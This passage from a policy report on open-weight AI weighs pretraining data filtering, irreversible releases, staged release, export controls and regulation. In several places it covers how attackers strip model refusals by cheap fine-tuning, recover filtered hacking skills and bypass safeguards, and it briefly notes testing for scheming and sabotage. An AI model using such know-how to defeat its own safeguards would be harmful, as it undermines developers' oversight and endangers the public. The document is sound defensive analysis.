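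Rathi and Radford found that undoing document removal took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found more than a tenfold advantage for their document filters. The two studies used different unlearning methods, subjects and model sizes. They also stopped retraining at different points, since Rathi and Radford continued until the model had fully caught up. A developer therefore cannot quote a single figure for the advantage of filtering over unlearning in a new model.

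Token filtering had fairly small side effects. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than usual in biology, with no loss in other subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. After the same training, the model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

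The effect on much larger models is less certain. Filtering slowed learning more as the models grew, which is encouraging. But recovering the capability took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models. That share fell more slowly for filtered models than for models that had undergone unlearning, and larger models take more compute to pretrain, so the total compute needed for recovery might still rise. Kimi K3 is over 1,500 times the size of the largest model in the study, so the results can't be extrapolated to it with any confidence.

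Small amounts of text that a filter misses may also matter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They found that imperfect labelling makes filtering less effective, though a developer can compensate by removing more text. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

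### What developers have tried in practice

The evidence from developers' own models is less impressive. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues report that halving some of the biology data had no clear effect on the model's biology scores. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because half the material may be enough to learn from. Suppose a model's score rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in relevant data. Halving the data would lower the score by 1.5 points, which OpenAI's small biology tests could easily miss, while removing 99% would lower it by 10 points.

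Casper and colleagues conclude that how well data filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. They also found comparisons difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data and trained new models from scratch. The filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing and preserved useful abilities. If a model had scored 55% on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a reduction of that size would take it to about 45%, still well above guessing.

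In a developer's report, "filtering" may also mean removing material that has little to do with dangerous capabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content before training the Beam model, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms for future work. Removing that material would do little to limit what the model knows about weapons or hacking.

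The most prominent recent case is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot then compared models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

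| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot achieved its goal by its own measure. K3.1 Pro trails DeepSeek's open model by about five points, but would have beaten it by about five without the removal. The removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

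But K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3. The released version scored 48 points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the 57-point gain made by the version without the removal. The released version also roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks in AISI's later tests. Moonshot therefore slowed a rapid increase in hacking ability, but nothing in these figures suggests that it made the model safe to release.

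Moonshot's approach also differs from the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The announcement on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the removal probably affected only that later training and left in place whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. The removal limited how far Moonshot developed an existing ability. Someone else should find it easier to develop that ability further than to teach a model the subject from scratch.

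The comparison doesn't show how much easier, because it doesn't include any attempt to restore the missing ability. The *CyberFactory* project nearly doubled another open-weight model's score on a different test of software flaws by retraining it on realistic tasks, so a well-equipped team could plausibly recover much of the difference. But the team might not bother, since DeepSeek's model already scores higher.

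### Where harmful and useful skills overlap

Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge is separate from useful knowledge. Few people outside specialist research need to know how to make a pathogen spread more easily. But in cybersecurity, someone who repairs a flaw often has to understand how an attacker would use it, and both must know how to code.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when it targets a narrow topic. For biological threats, a developer can filter that broadly without giving up too much. Filtering all of computer security would remove the knowledge defenders need, and might make the model worse at writing secure programs. The survey lists this overlap between what attackers and defenders need to know among its unanswered questions.

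The Kimi figures are consistent with a strong overlap. K3.1 Pro made most of its hacking gains without the material Moonshot removed, perhaps because it became better at programming and long tasks in general. The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. OpenAI's gpt-oss also fits, since its main weaknesses in hacking were poor planning and misuse of tools, which any developer of a coding assistant would want to fix.

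Another explanation is that Moonshot may have missed much of the relevant material, in which case a stricter filter would have done more. The difference matters because developers can improve a filter but can't easily separate hacking from programming if they are largely the same skill. Training several versions of a model with progressively stricter filters would help show which explanation is right. If hacking scores fell well before coding scores did, the skills would be at least partly separable.

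In July 2026, Thinking Machines asked whether changes to pretraining data or later training could reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge. It called this "an active research question rather than an established solution". Focusing on specialised knowledge is sensible because filtering has worked best there, but this focus may leave out much of hacking.

A month later, Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its training service. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the company suggests that some cyber skills, such as detecting intrusions and strengthening systems, mostly help defenders, while others, such as exploiting flaws and avoiding detection, mostly help attackers. It asks whether fine-tuning could improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving its offensive ones.

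Improving a model's defensive skill may be more achievable than removing its offensive skill, because it doesn't require removing anything the model has learned. But it would also do less, because a model that becomes much better at defence and no worse at attack is just as useful to an attacker as before. Whether the world is safer then depends on how quickly defenders use the new skills.

### Problems nobody has solved

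The survey by Casper and colleagues lists 16 open problems in five areas, including training data, tamper-resistant training and ways of testing models after modification. Several concern what a filter might miss. Internet text comes in many languages, and models increasingly learn from images too, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* handled only text. A model might also piece together a dangerous ability from individually harmless documents, and no current theory predicts when this would happen.

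Studies also measure resistance in different units, such as steps, tokens, computing or effort, and a defence that looks strong against one kind of modification can fail against another. A figure such as "10,000 steps" therefore can't be compared directly with a result from another study. It would be more useful to know which capabilities someone could restore with a budget of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000, including the cost of data and expertise, and how that compares with an unprotected model.

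Developers also get little chance to correct a weak pretraining filter. They have to choose the filter before the most expensive stage of training and may discover only at the end that it was too weak, when fixing it could mean repeating the whole run. A developer that finds the weakness before release can still keep the weights private while it decides what to do.

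## Can a release be reversed?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can delete its own copy but not the copies other people have made. Microsoft withdrew a model within hours of releasing it in 2024, and people were still downloading it two years later. Hosting sites, cloud companies and governments can make a dangerous model harder to find or run, though these measures mostly affect casual users and law-abiding companies. Delaying publication keeps more options open, but it has drawbacks and isn't always worthwhile.

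### Responding to a newly found danger

Suppose someone discovers, six months after a model's release, how to get dangerous help from it. The developer's options depend on whether it still controls the model.

| Response | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The developer corrects the model for every user at once | The developer publishes a corrected version, but users can keep the old one |
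| Restrict | The developer blocks certain requests, users or countries | The developer can do this only on its own service |
| Monitor | The developer checks customers' requests for further misuse | The developer sees nothing that happens on private machines |
| Withdraw | The developer ends all access | The developer deletes its own copy |

A corrected version of an open-weight model helps people who want to use it safely. Attackers have no reason to install it.

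A developer can withdraw a closed model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company at 5:21 pm on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later.

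Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It said the government had evidence only of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost two weeks of access for no good reason. Users of an open-weight model would have kept access, because nobody could have switched off their copies. But attackers would also keep their copies of a model that was truly dangerous.

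Developers of closed models also rely on this control in their ordinary safety plans. Anthropic suspects that no company can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and expects people to find general bypasses eventually. It therefore plans to detect successful attempts and shut them down, and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help with this. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies that other people run, so the safeguards have to work from the first day.

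Withdrawing a closed model doesn't undo everything either. Users keep the programs and advice they got from it, and someone may have used its answers to train an open model.

### What happened to WizardLM-2 and Llama

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. The team apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to Android Authority. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes an employee as saying that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. The researchers therefore failed to follow Microsoft's procedure for preventing such a release.

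By the time Microsoft deleted the model, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* recounts that a commercial host had also begun offering it to customers.

That judgement has held up. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for one of the new uploads, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Another company, Featherless, was still listing the model for its customers in May 2026 on its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) page.

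WizardLM-2 is good evidence about copying but not about harm, because Microsoft had missed a test rather than found a danger. Hosts might cooperate more if a developer announced that its model could help someone cause mass deaths, but attackers would also learn from the announcement which model to look for.

Meta lost control of its first Llama model without releasing the weights publicly. In February 2023, it offered them to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported the next month that someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and that several torrents, which let users pass files directly to one another, soon made the model easy to get.

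The leak shows that sharing weights with even a limited group is risky. If each of 200 recipients independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer can avoid most of this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting outside testers use the model there.

### Making a published model harder to use

Reversing a release would mean deleting every copy, including those on private drives, and nobody could check that this had happened. Reducing later use is a more modest goal, because it requires only that fewer people find the model, run it or succeed in misusing it.

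**Hosting sites.** Hugging Face can delete a model from the place where most people would look for it. Its policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company enforces this unevenly. In October 2026, it removed a modified model that the uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but it left similar models from the same uploader online and did not explain why. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. The policy doesn't clearly cover most of them, because removing a model's safeguards doesn't by itself show that someone designed it for attacks.

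Stricter enforcement could stop many casual users. Three publishers made about half of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted, so removing their uploads would eliminate those copies until someone uploaded them again. But the people it stopped would probably be the least dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and removal stops 800 casual users, each with a 1% chance of success, but not 200 determined ones, each with a 10% chance. The number of users falls by 80%, but the expected number of successes falls by only 29%, from 28 to 20.

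Other distributors also make removal less effective. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises copies of open models that "can never be taken down". The claim is too strong because a torrent works only while somebody shares the files, but a popular model is likely to have plenty of people willing to do so.

A licence can deter companies with a reputation to protect and assets a court could seize, but it has little effect on an anonymous attacker or a foreign army. The developer may also be unable to revoke it. The surviving WizardLM-2 page, for example, lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people redistribute a model and which the licensor cannot revoke from users who comply with it. A developer can put stricter terms on its next version, but these don't apply to copies it has already licensed.

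A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers has much the same control over them as a closed developer has. It can monitor their requests, close their accounts or stop offering the model. The original developer can't force it to take these steps if the licence allows the service. AISI ran its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro through third-party providers, so closing the developers' own services would not end access to the models.

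Companies that rent out bare machines have less control, because they often can't tell which model a customer is running. They can check who is renting a large number of processors, but a customer they turn away may find a less careful provider in another country.

**Hardware.** Very large models are difficult to run without a cloud company's help. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take at least 35 processors with 80 gigabytes each, compared with two for WizardLM-2's 141 billion parameters. Most individuals would have to rent that equipment, which gives cloud companies more influence over the largest models than over small ones.

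This barrier weakens as developers fit the same ability into smaller models. If the model size needed for a dangerous task halved every year, a task that takes 35 processors today would take five three years from now.

Limits on chip sales mostly affect models that don't exist yet. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for keeping powerful chips out of China partly because this would hamper the training of models beyond the reach of US law. Such limits could delay a more dangerous release, but people can still use the chips they have to run models that are already published.

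### What export controls can still do

Export controls require a government licence before someone sends certain technology abroad or gives foreigners access to it. The June order to Anthropic was an export control, and Harvard Law Review says it "effectively withdrew a technology globally". The order also raised the unsettled legal question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt.

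The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic controlled access to both models. A similar order to Moonshot after it published Kimi K3 could have shut down Moonshot's own service, but not the copies on other people's machines. Khawam argues that, for published weights, export controls can still work "but only at the right chokepoints".

An earlier US rule, issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule did not cover open-weight models, so a company would have needed a licence to send a sufficiently large model to one foreign customer, but not to publish it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this gap. In June 2026, Chris McGuire said on the podcast ChinaTalk that the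 Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models.

A government could instead require a licence before anyone publishes a powerful model. According to Just Security, developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights, "destroying the core of open access". A licence rule would also do little about domestic misuse. In the United States, it might face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear whether model weights count as protected speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

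A developer's home country has the best chance of stopping publication. In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described reports that China was considering export limits on new open-weight models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft rules China proposed in October exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases. The rules could therefore affect future releases but not existing ones.

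Other governments have to act indirectly. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Sanctions could discourage those developers from releasing more models, but could not retrieve weights they had already published.

Some US officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Amodei argued that this would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban could even weaken defence, because companies that obeyed it would lose access to models that attackers would keep using. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, for example, it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse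 more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren quotes the company as saying this took hours instead of the usual days.

### When waiting is worth the cost

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication. This makes a *staged release*, which widens access in steps before the developer publishes the weights, more valuable than a comparison of today's benefits and risks would suggest. But it doesn't mean developers should always wait.

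In an invented example, releasing a model immediately is worth 10 units more than a staged release, because people benefit from it sooner. There is a 5% chance that later elicitation will reveal a way to use the model that causes 300 units of harm. Staging would avoid 80% of that harm, so its expected saving is

0.05 × 300 × 0.8 = 12

Staging saves 12 units and loses 10, so it is worthwhile. If the chance of danger is only 3%, it saves 7.2 units and is not worthwhile. The savings and losses are equal when the chance is about 4.2%. A developer would struggle to estimate the chance of an undiscovered danger precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that.

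Changing the other assumptions can also reverse the result. In the table below, the chance of danger is 5% except in the second row.

| Situation | Staging saves | Staging costs | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Chance of danger is 3% | 7.2 | 10 | No |
| Public models would cause 90% of the harm anyway | 1.2 | 10 | No |
| Public models also provide 90% of the benefit of early release | 1.2 | 1 | Yes |
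| Staging avoids only 40% of the harm | 6 | 10 | No |
| Finding the danger means losing the model's lasting benefits | 12 | 13.6 | No |

If equivalent models are already public, waiting prevents much less harm, but early release also benefits users less if they already have one of those models. If existing models reduce both the harm and the benefit of early release by 90%, staging is still worthwhile, but its advantage over immediate release is much smaller.

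The assumption that staging avoids 80% of the harm is demanding, because testers have to find the danger before publication and the developer then has to fix it or keep the weights private. A stage lasting a few months will miss a danger that depends on a technique invented two years later. Longer stages allow more time for discovery but increase the loss from delay. If each month of delay loses 2 units, the example's loss of 10 units corresponds to a five-month stage. If a two-month stage were enough to avoid half of the harm, it would prevent 7.5 units of harm and lose 4 to delay, for a net gain of 3.5 units, compared with 2 units for the five-month stage.

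The last row counts benefits that continue for years. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that many technology companies signed, compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Amodei, who did not sign it, also calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Suppose such benefits are worth 100 units if release is immediate and 90 if it is staged. If testers find the danger and the developer never publishes, society loses the remaining 90. In the example, this happens 4% of the time (80% of 5%), assuming that staging either prevents all of the harm or none of it. This adds an expected loss of 3.6 units to the 10 lost through staging, for a total of 13.6.

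The developer could recover some of that loss by offering the model as a closed service. If the service preserved half of the 90 units, the total loss from staging would fall to 11.8, slightly less than the 12 it saves.

Delaying a release can also reduce harm even if developers learn nothing new about the model in the meantime. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to prepare. A later open release gives defenders more time if they can use the best closed models and do use them to repair their systems. Defenders who need an open model, as Hugging Face did, would have to wait for the release.

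The size of the possible harm can matter even more than these adjustments. If the danger in the original example would cause 30,000 units of harm instead of 300, staging would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.04%, so a developer could have good reason to wait even if it thought the danger very unlikely.

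## How do developers and governments decide what may be released?

Developers mostly decide for themselves when to publish a model's weights. Some first retrain the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, while others have shown no sign of testing a version with its refusals removed. The European Union's code of practice ties testing effort to what attackers could do, but only for models classified as posing systemic risk. State laws in the US make large developers publish their safety procedures but let them decide how much elicitation to do. A US Senate proposal that would let the government block unsafe models stalled in September 2026.

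### What developers do before publishing

OpenAI's procedure for gpt-oss was unusually demanding. Wallace and colleagues trained the model as an attacker with a seven-figure budget could, outside reviewers criticised the plan, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group made the final judgement. But OpenAI kept its thresholds private, and no rule requires other developers to follow the same procedure.

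Moonshot has moved faster, releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 4 November, according to Raschka. It disclosed that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and how much this lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test. The twelve days between release and publication of the weights were long enough to run automated cyber tests, but not a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks. AISI published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 in December, when anyone could already download Kimi.

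Developers' written policies are a poor guide to how hard they will try to elicit a model's capabilities. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, and none earned more than 35% of the marks. One developer lost half its marks on whether it matched elicitation to the likely attackers. This failure matters most for open weights, because the developer can't tighten access after release.

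### Thinking Machines' two tests

The start-up Thinking Machines published a general policy on 31 July 2026, about two weeks after it released Inkling. Under this policy, the company considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it.

The company judges the model by asking what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. A developer can answer the last question only by removing the guardrails and testing again, so the policy requires at least some elicitation.

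Readiness requires several layers of defence. Organisations need to be able to patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and researchers need to develop AI tools that strengthen defences at scale. A model that is too risky to release today could therefore become acceptable, without being changed, once defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit. But users' elicitation methods will improve in the meantime, so a developer that waits also needs to repeat its capability tests.

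**The Inkling assessment.** The company ran three groups of internal tests on Inkling and Inkling-Small:

- Tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, which covered both what the models knew and whether they could use it in realistic settings.
- Tests of other misuse, including direct requests for harmful content and the models' behaviour when they had tools.
- Tests that paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

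Both models performed in line with other open-weight models in all three groups. Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, the areas where a skilled attacker's effort could matter most.

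The company credits OpenAI with the approach behind its worst-case fine-tuning study. It found that Inkling was unlikely to add much marginal risk, but this finding is only as reliable as the comparison with older models. If testers elicited less from Inkling than the public has already elicited from those models, a result "in line with" theirs could hide a real increase.

For more dangerous models, Thinking Machines proposes a staged release that would widen access gradually and give each group a different kind of access for a different purpose.

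| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted defenders | Use the model through the developer's service | Find and repair weaknesses early |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune it on the developer's machines | Build tools that detect or block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Study its internal workings | Find out how safeguards fail and how capable the model could become |
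| The public | Use it under monitoring | Reveal patterns of misuse before the controls come off |

Anthropic similarly gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations before any public release. Under the Thinking Machines policy, access widens only when the evidence supports it, and the stages don't have to end with publishing the weights. The stages also need to be short, because defenders gain little from studying a model that other models have overtaken.

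Staging can also add elicitation effort that a single developer couldn't supply. When customers fine-tune a hosted model for their own work, they try data and methods the developer would not have thought of, and the developer can monitor them and revoke access if something goes wrong. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so the proposal also suits its business. The evidence will still be incomplete, because someone planning an attack has good reason to keep a promising method secret until the weights are public.

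Inkling skipped the monitored public stage. When the model launched, Axios reported that its full weights were already on Hugging Face and that it was also available on Tinker. Skipping that stage is defensible for a model well behind the frontier, but it means Inkling offers little evidence about how staged release would work for a dangerous model.

Thinking Machines describes its post as "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". The company has yet to decide what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should halt progress, and how to measure readiness. Until then, the policy can't stop a release the company wants to make. It plans to publish more detail, including stop conditions.

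### A proposed standard for open weights

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues set a more demanding standard for elicitation. They call worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and ask developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, a stronger attacker than OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously retrains the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the response under the framework can only come from other parts of society, such as hosting platforms and defenders.

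A developer assigns the zone by making a "holistic judgment" of the model's capabilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. This makes sense in principle because the same model is less dangerous where defences are better. But METR's complaint about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds applies here too, unless the developer says in advance which results would put a model in the red zone.

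The framework also allows simpler evaluation for models well below the frontier. This saves small developers a great deal of money, but they have to test a model to find out whether it qualifies. A model that looks far behind the frontier after light elicitation may be much closer after a well-funded team has retrained it. Developers could run a short worst-case study before deciding to use the simpler evaluation.

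Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, offers its own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The company cited dual-use risks and first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that a leading Chinese developer is willing to delay publication for safety reasons. The framework lists these steps in order but doesn't include how much elicitation the partners attempted.

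Özcan and colleagues had proposed a similar principle in *Beyond the Binary*, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Developers that disagree with these proposals do not have to follow them.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, whether or not they publish the weights. It exempts models with free and open-source licences from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

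The Act doesn't specify how much effort testers should put into elicitation, but its code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives more detail. Signatories promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning, better scaffolds and more inference compute, and to at least match the elicitation abilities of relevant attackers. They must also leave a safety margin in case tests elicited too little or capabilities improve later. This is a high standard for open-weight models, because developers can't keep the most capable attackers from using them.

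Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. The commitment therefore covers Amazon's Ergo, published in December 2026, and Mistral's Large 4, published in October, if those models count as posing systemic risk.

Many capable models may not count. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. Each H100 processor can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the run used no more than

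2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

at that precision. Real training is well below the maximum speed. The model that OpenAI thought worth testing against a worst-case attacker was therefore probably too small for the Act's presumption. As training becomes more efficient, more models with the same abilities will fall under a fixed compute threshold.

The law also does little to constrain people who modify a published model. Tse and colleagues explain that a modifier becomes a "provider", with a provider's duties, only after significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original. Davidson and colleagues surveyed fine-tuning methods that typically used less than 1%, so someone could remove a model's refusals and share the result while staying well below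 the threshold.

According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a reason to test properly before release. But the EU AI Act doesn't require them to wait for official approval, and a later restriction could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

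### What American states and China require

In the United States, the main binding rules come from states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all focus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 13 times the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120b, and puts its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so the law applies to open-weight models. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and decide whether to deploy a model, but they choose the elicitation methods themselves.

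New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to The Paypers, they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer did the elicitation it promised, but a developer that promised little could pass without testing much.

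California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that its model adds little, but can't use this exclusion to cite a rival's open-weight model. This in effect makes search engines the baseline for information, so a series of releases that each add a little can't lower the standard.

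The definition covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Thousands of small cyberattacks like those the NCSC reported in November would not qualify, however much damage they did together. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill with text dated 22 July, uses the same figures.

China's draft export rules instead control where technology goes. AsiaOne reports that the October draft lists 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The licensing provision suggests that a developer might still need permission to publish a new model, which would give the Chinese government a chance to require tests first. AsiaOne says the rules aim partly to prevent misuse, but export controls alone don't specify how much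 elicitation effort tests must involve.

TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has called for stronger safety measures in the open-source ecosystem, including shared rules and clear lists of prohibited uses. Such lists may guide companies that adapt a model, but they won't stop someone who intends to ignore them.

### The Senate bill that stalled

The most direct American proposal would let the federal government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft, which Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. It would override state AI laws, which could remove the Illinois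 audits.

The commerce secretary might also gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If "reasonable steps" meant testing an open-weight model only as released, a developer could comply while missing most of what attackers could elicit. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. One of the main disputes was over who would run the tests.

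On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill within days. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The news outlet Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

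An injunction would come too late once a model's weights were published. A law covering open-weight models would therefore need a review period before release that gives testers time to fine-tune the model and try it with good scaffolds.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The title of Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) gives their stated priority. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would create requirements for frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Other members of Congress want more open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

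The Trump administration already runs a voluntary safety review, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). If so, the review leaves out the models whose developers, unlike those of closed models, can't correct a mistake after release.

### The case against blanket bans

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 prompted a public argument about restricting open weights. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had signed a letter against "premature restrictions". The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Their best argument is that closed models aren't safe by default. Attackers can steal or misuse them, outsiders may not notice when they fail, and relying on a few companies creates single points of failure. The signatories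 also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

This is a strong case against banning open weights as a category, though a weaker one against testing individual models. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time a model has caused harm, its weights are already public. Defenders can also get early access to a model through a staged release.

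Anthropic didn't sign, though it also opposes a ban. In the company's July statement, Dario Amodei argued for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic wants the test results to determine whether open models pose more risk. Amodei doubts that broad access always favours defenders. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might act quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

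Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, reply that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit. Their argument for scrutiny may still be right, but their interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone other than a competitor to design and run the tests. An exemption for less capable models would also protect most small developers.

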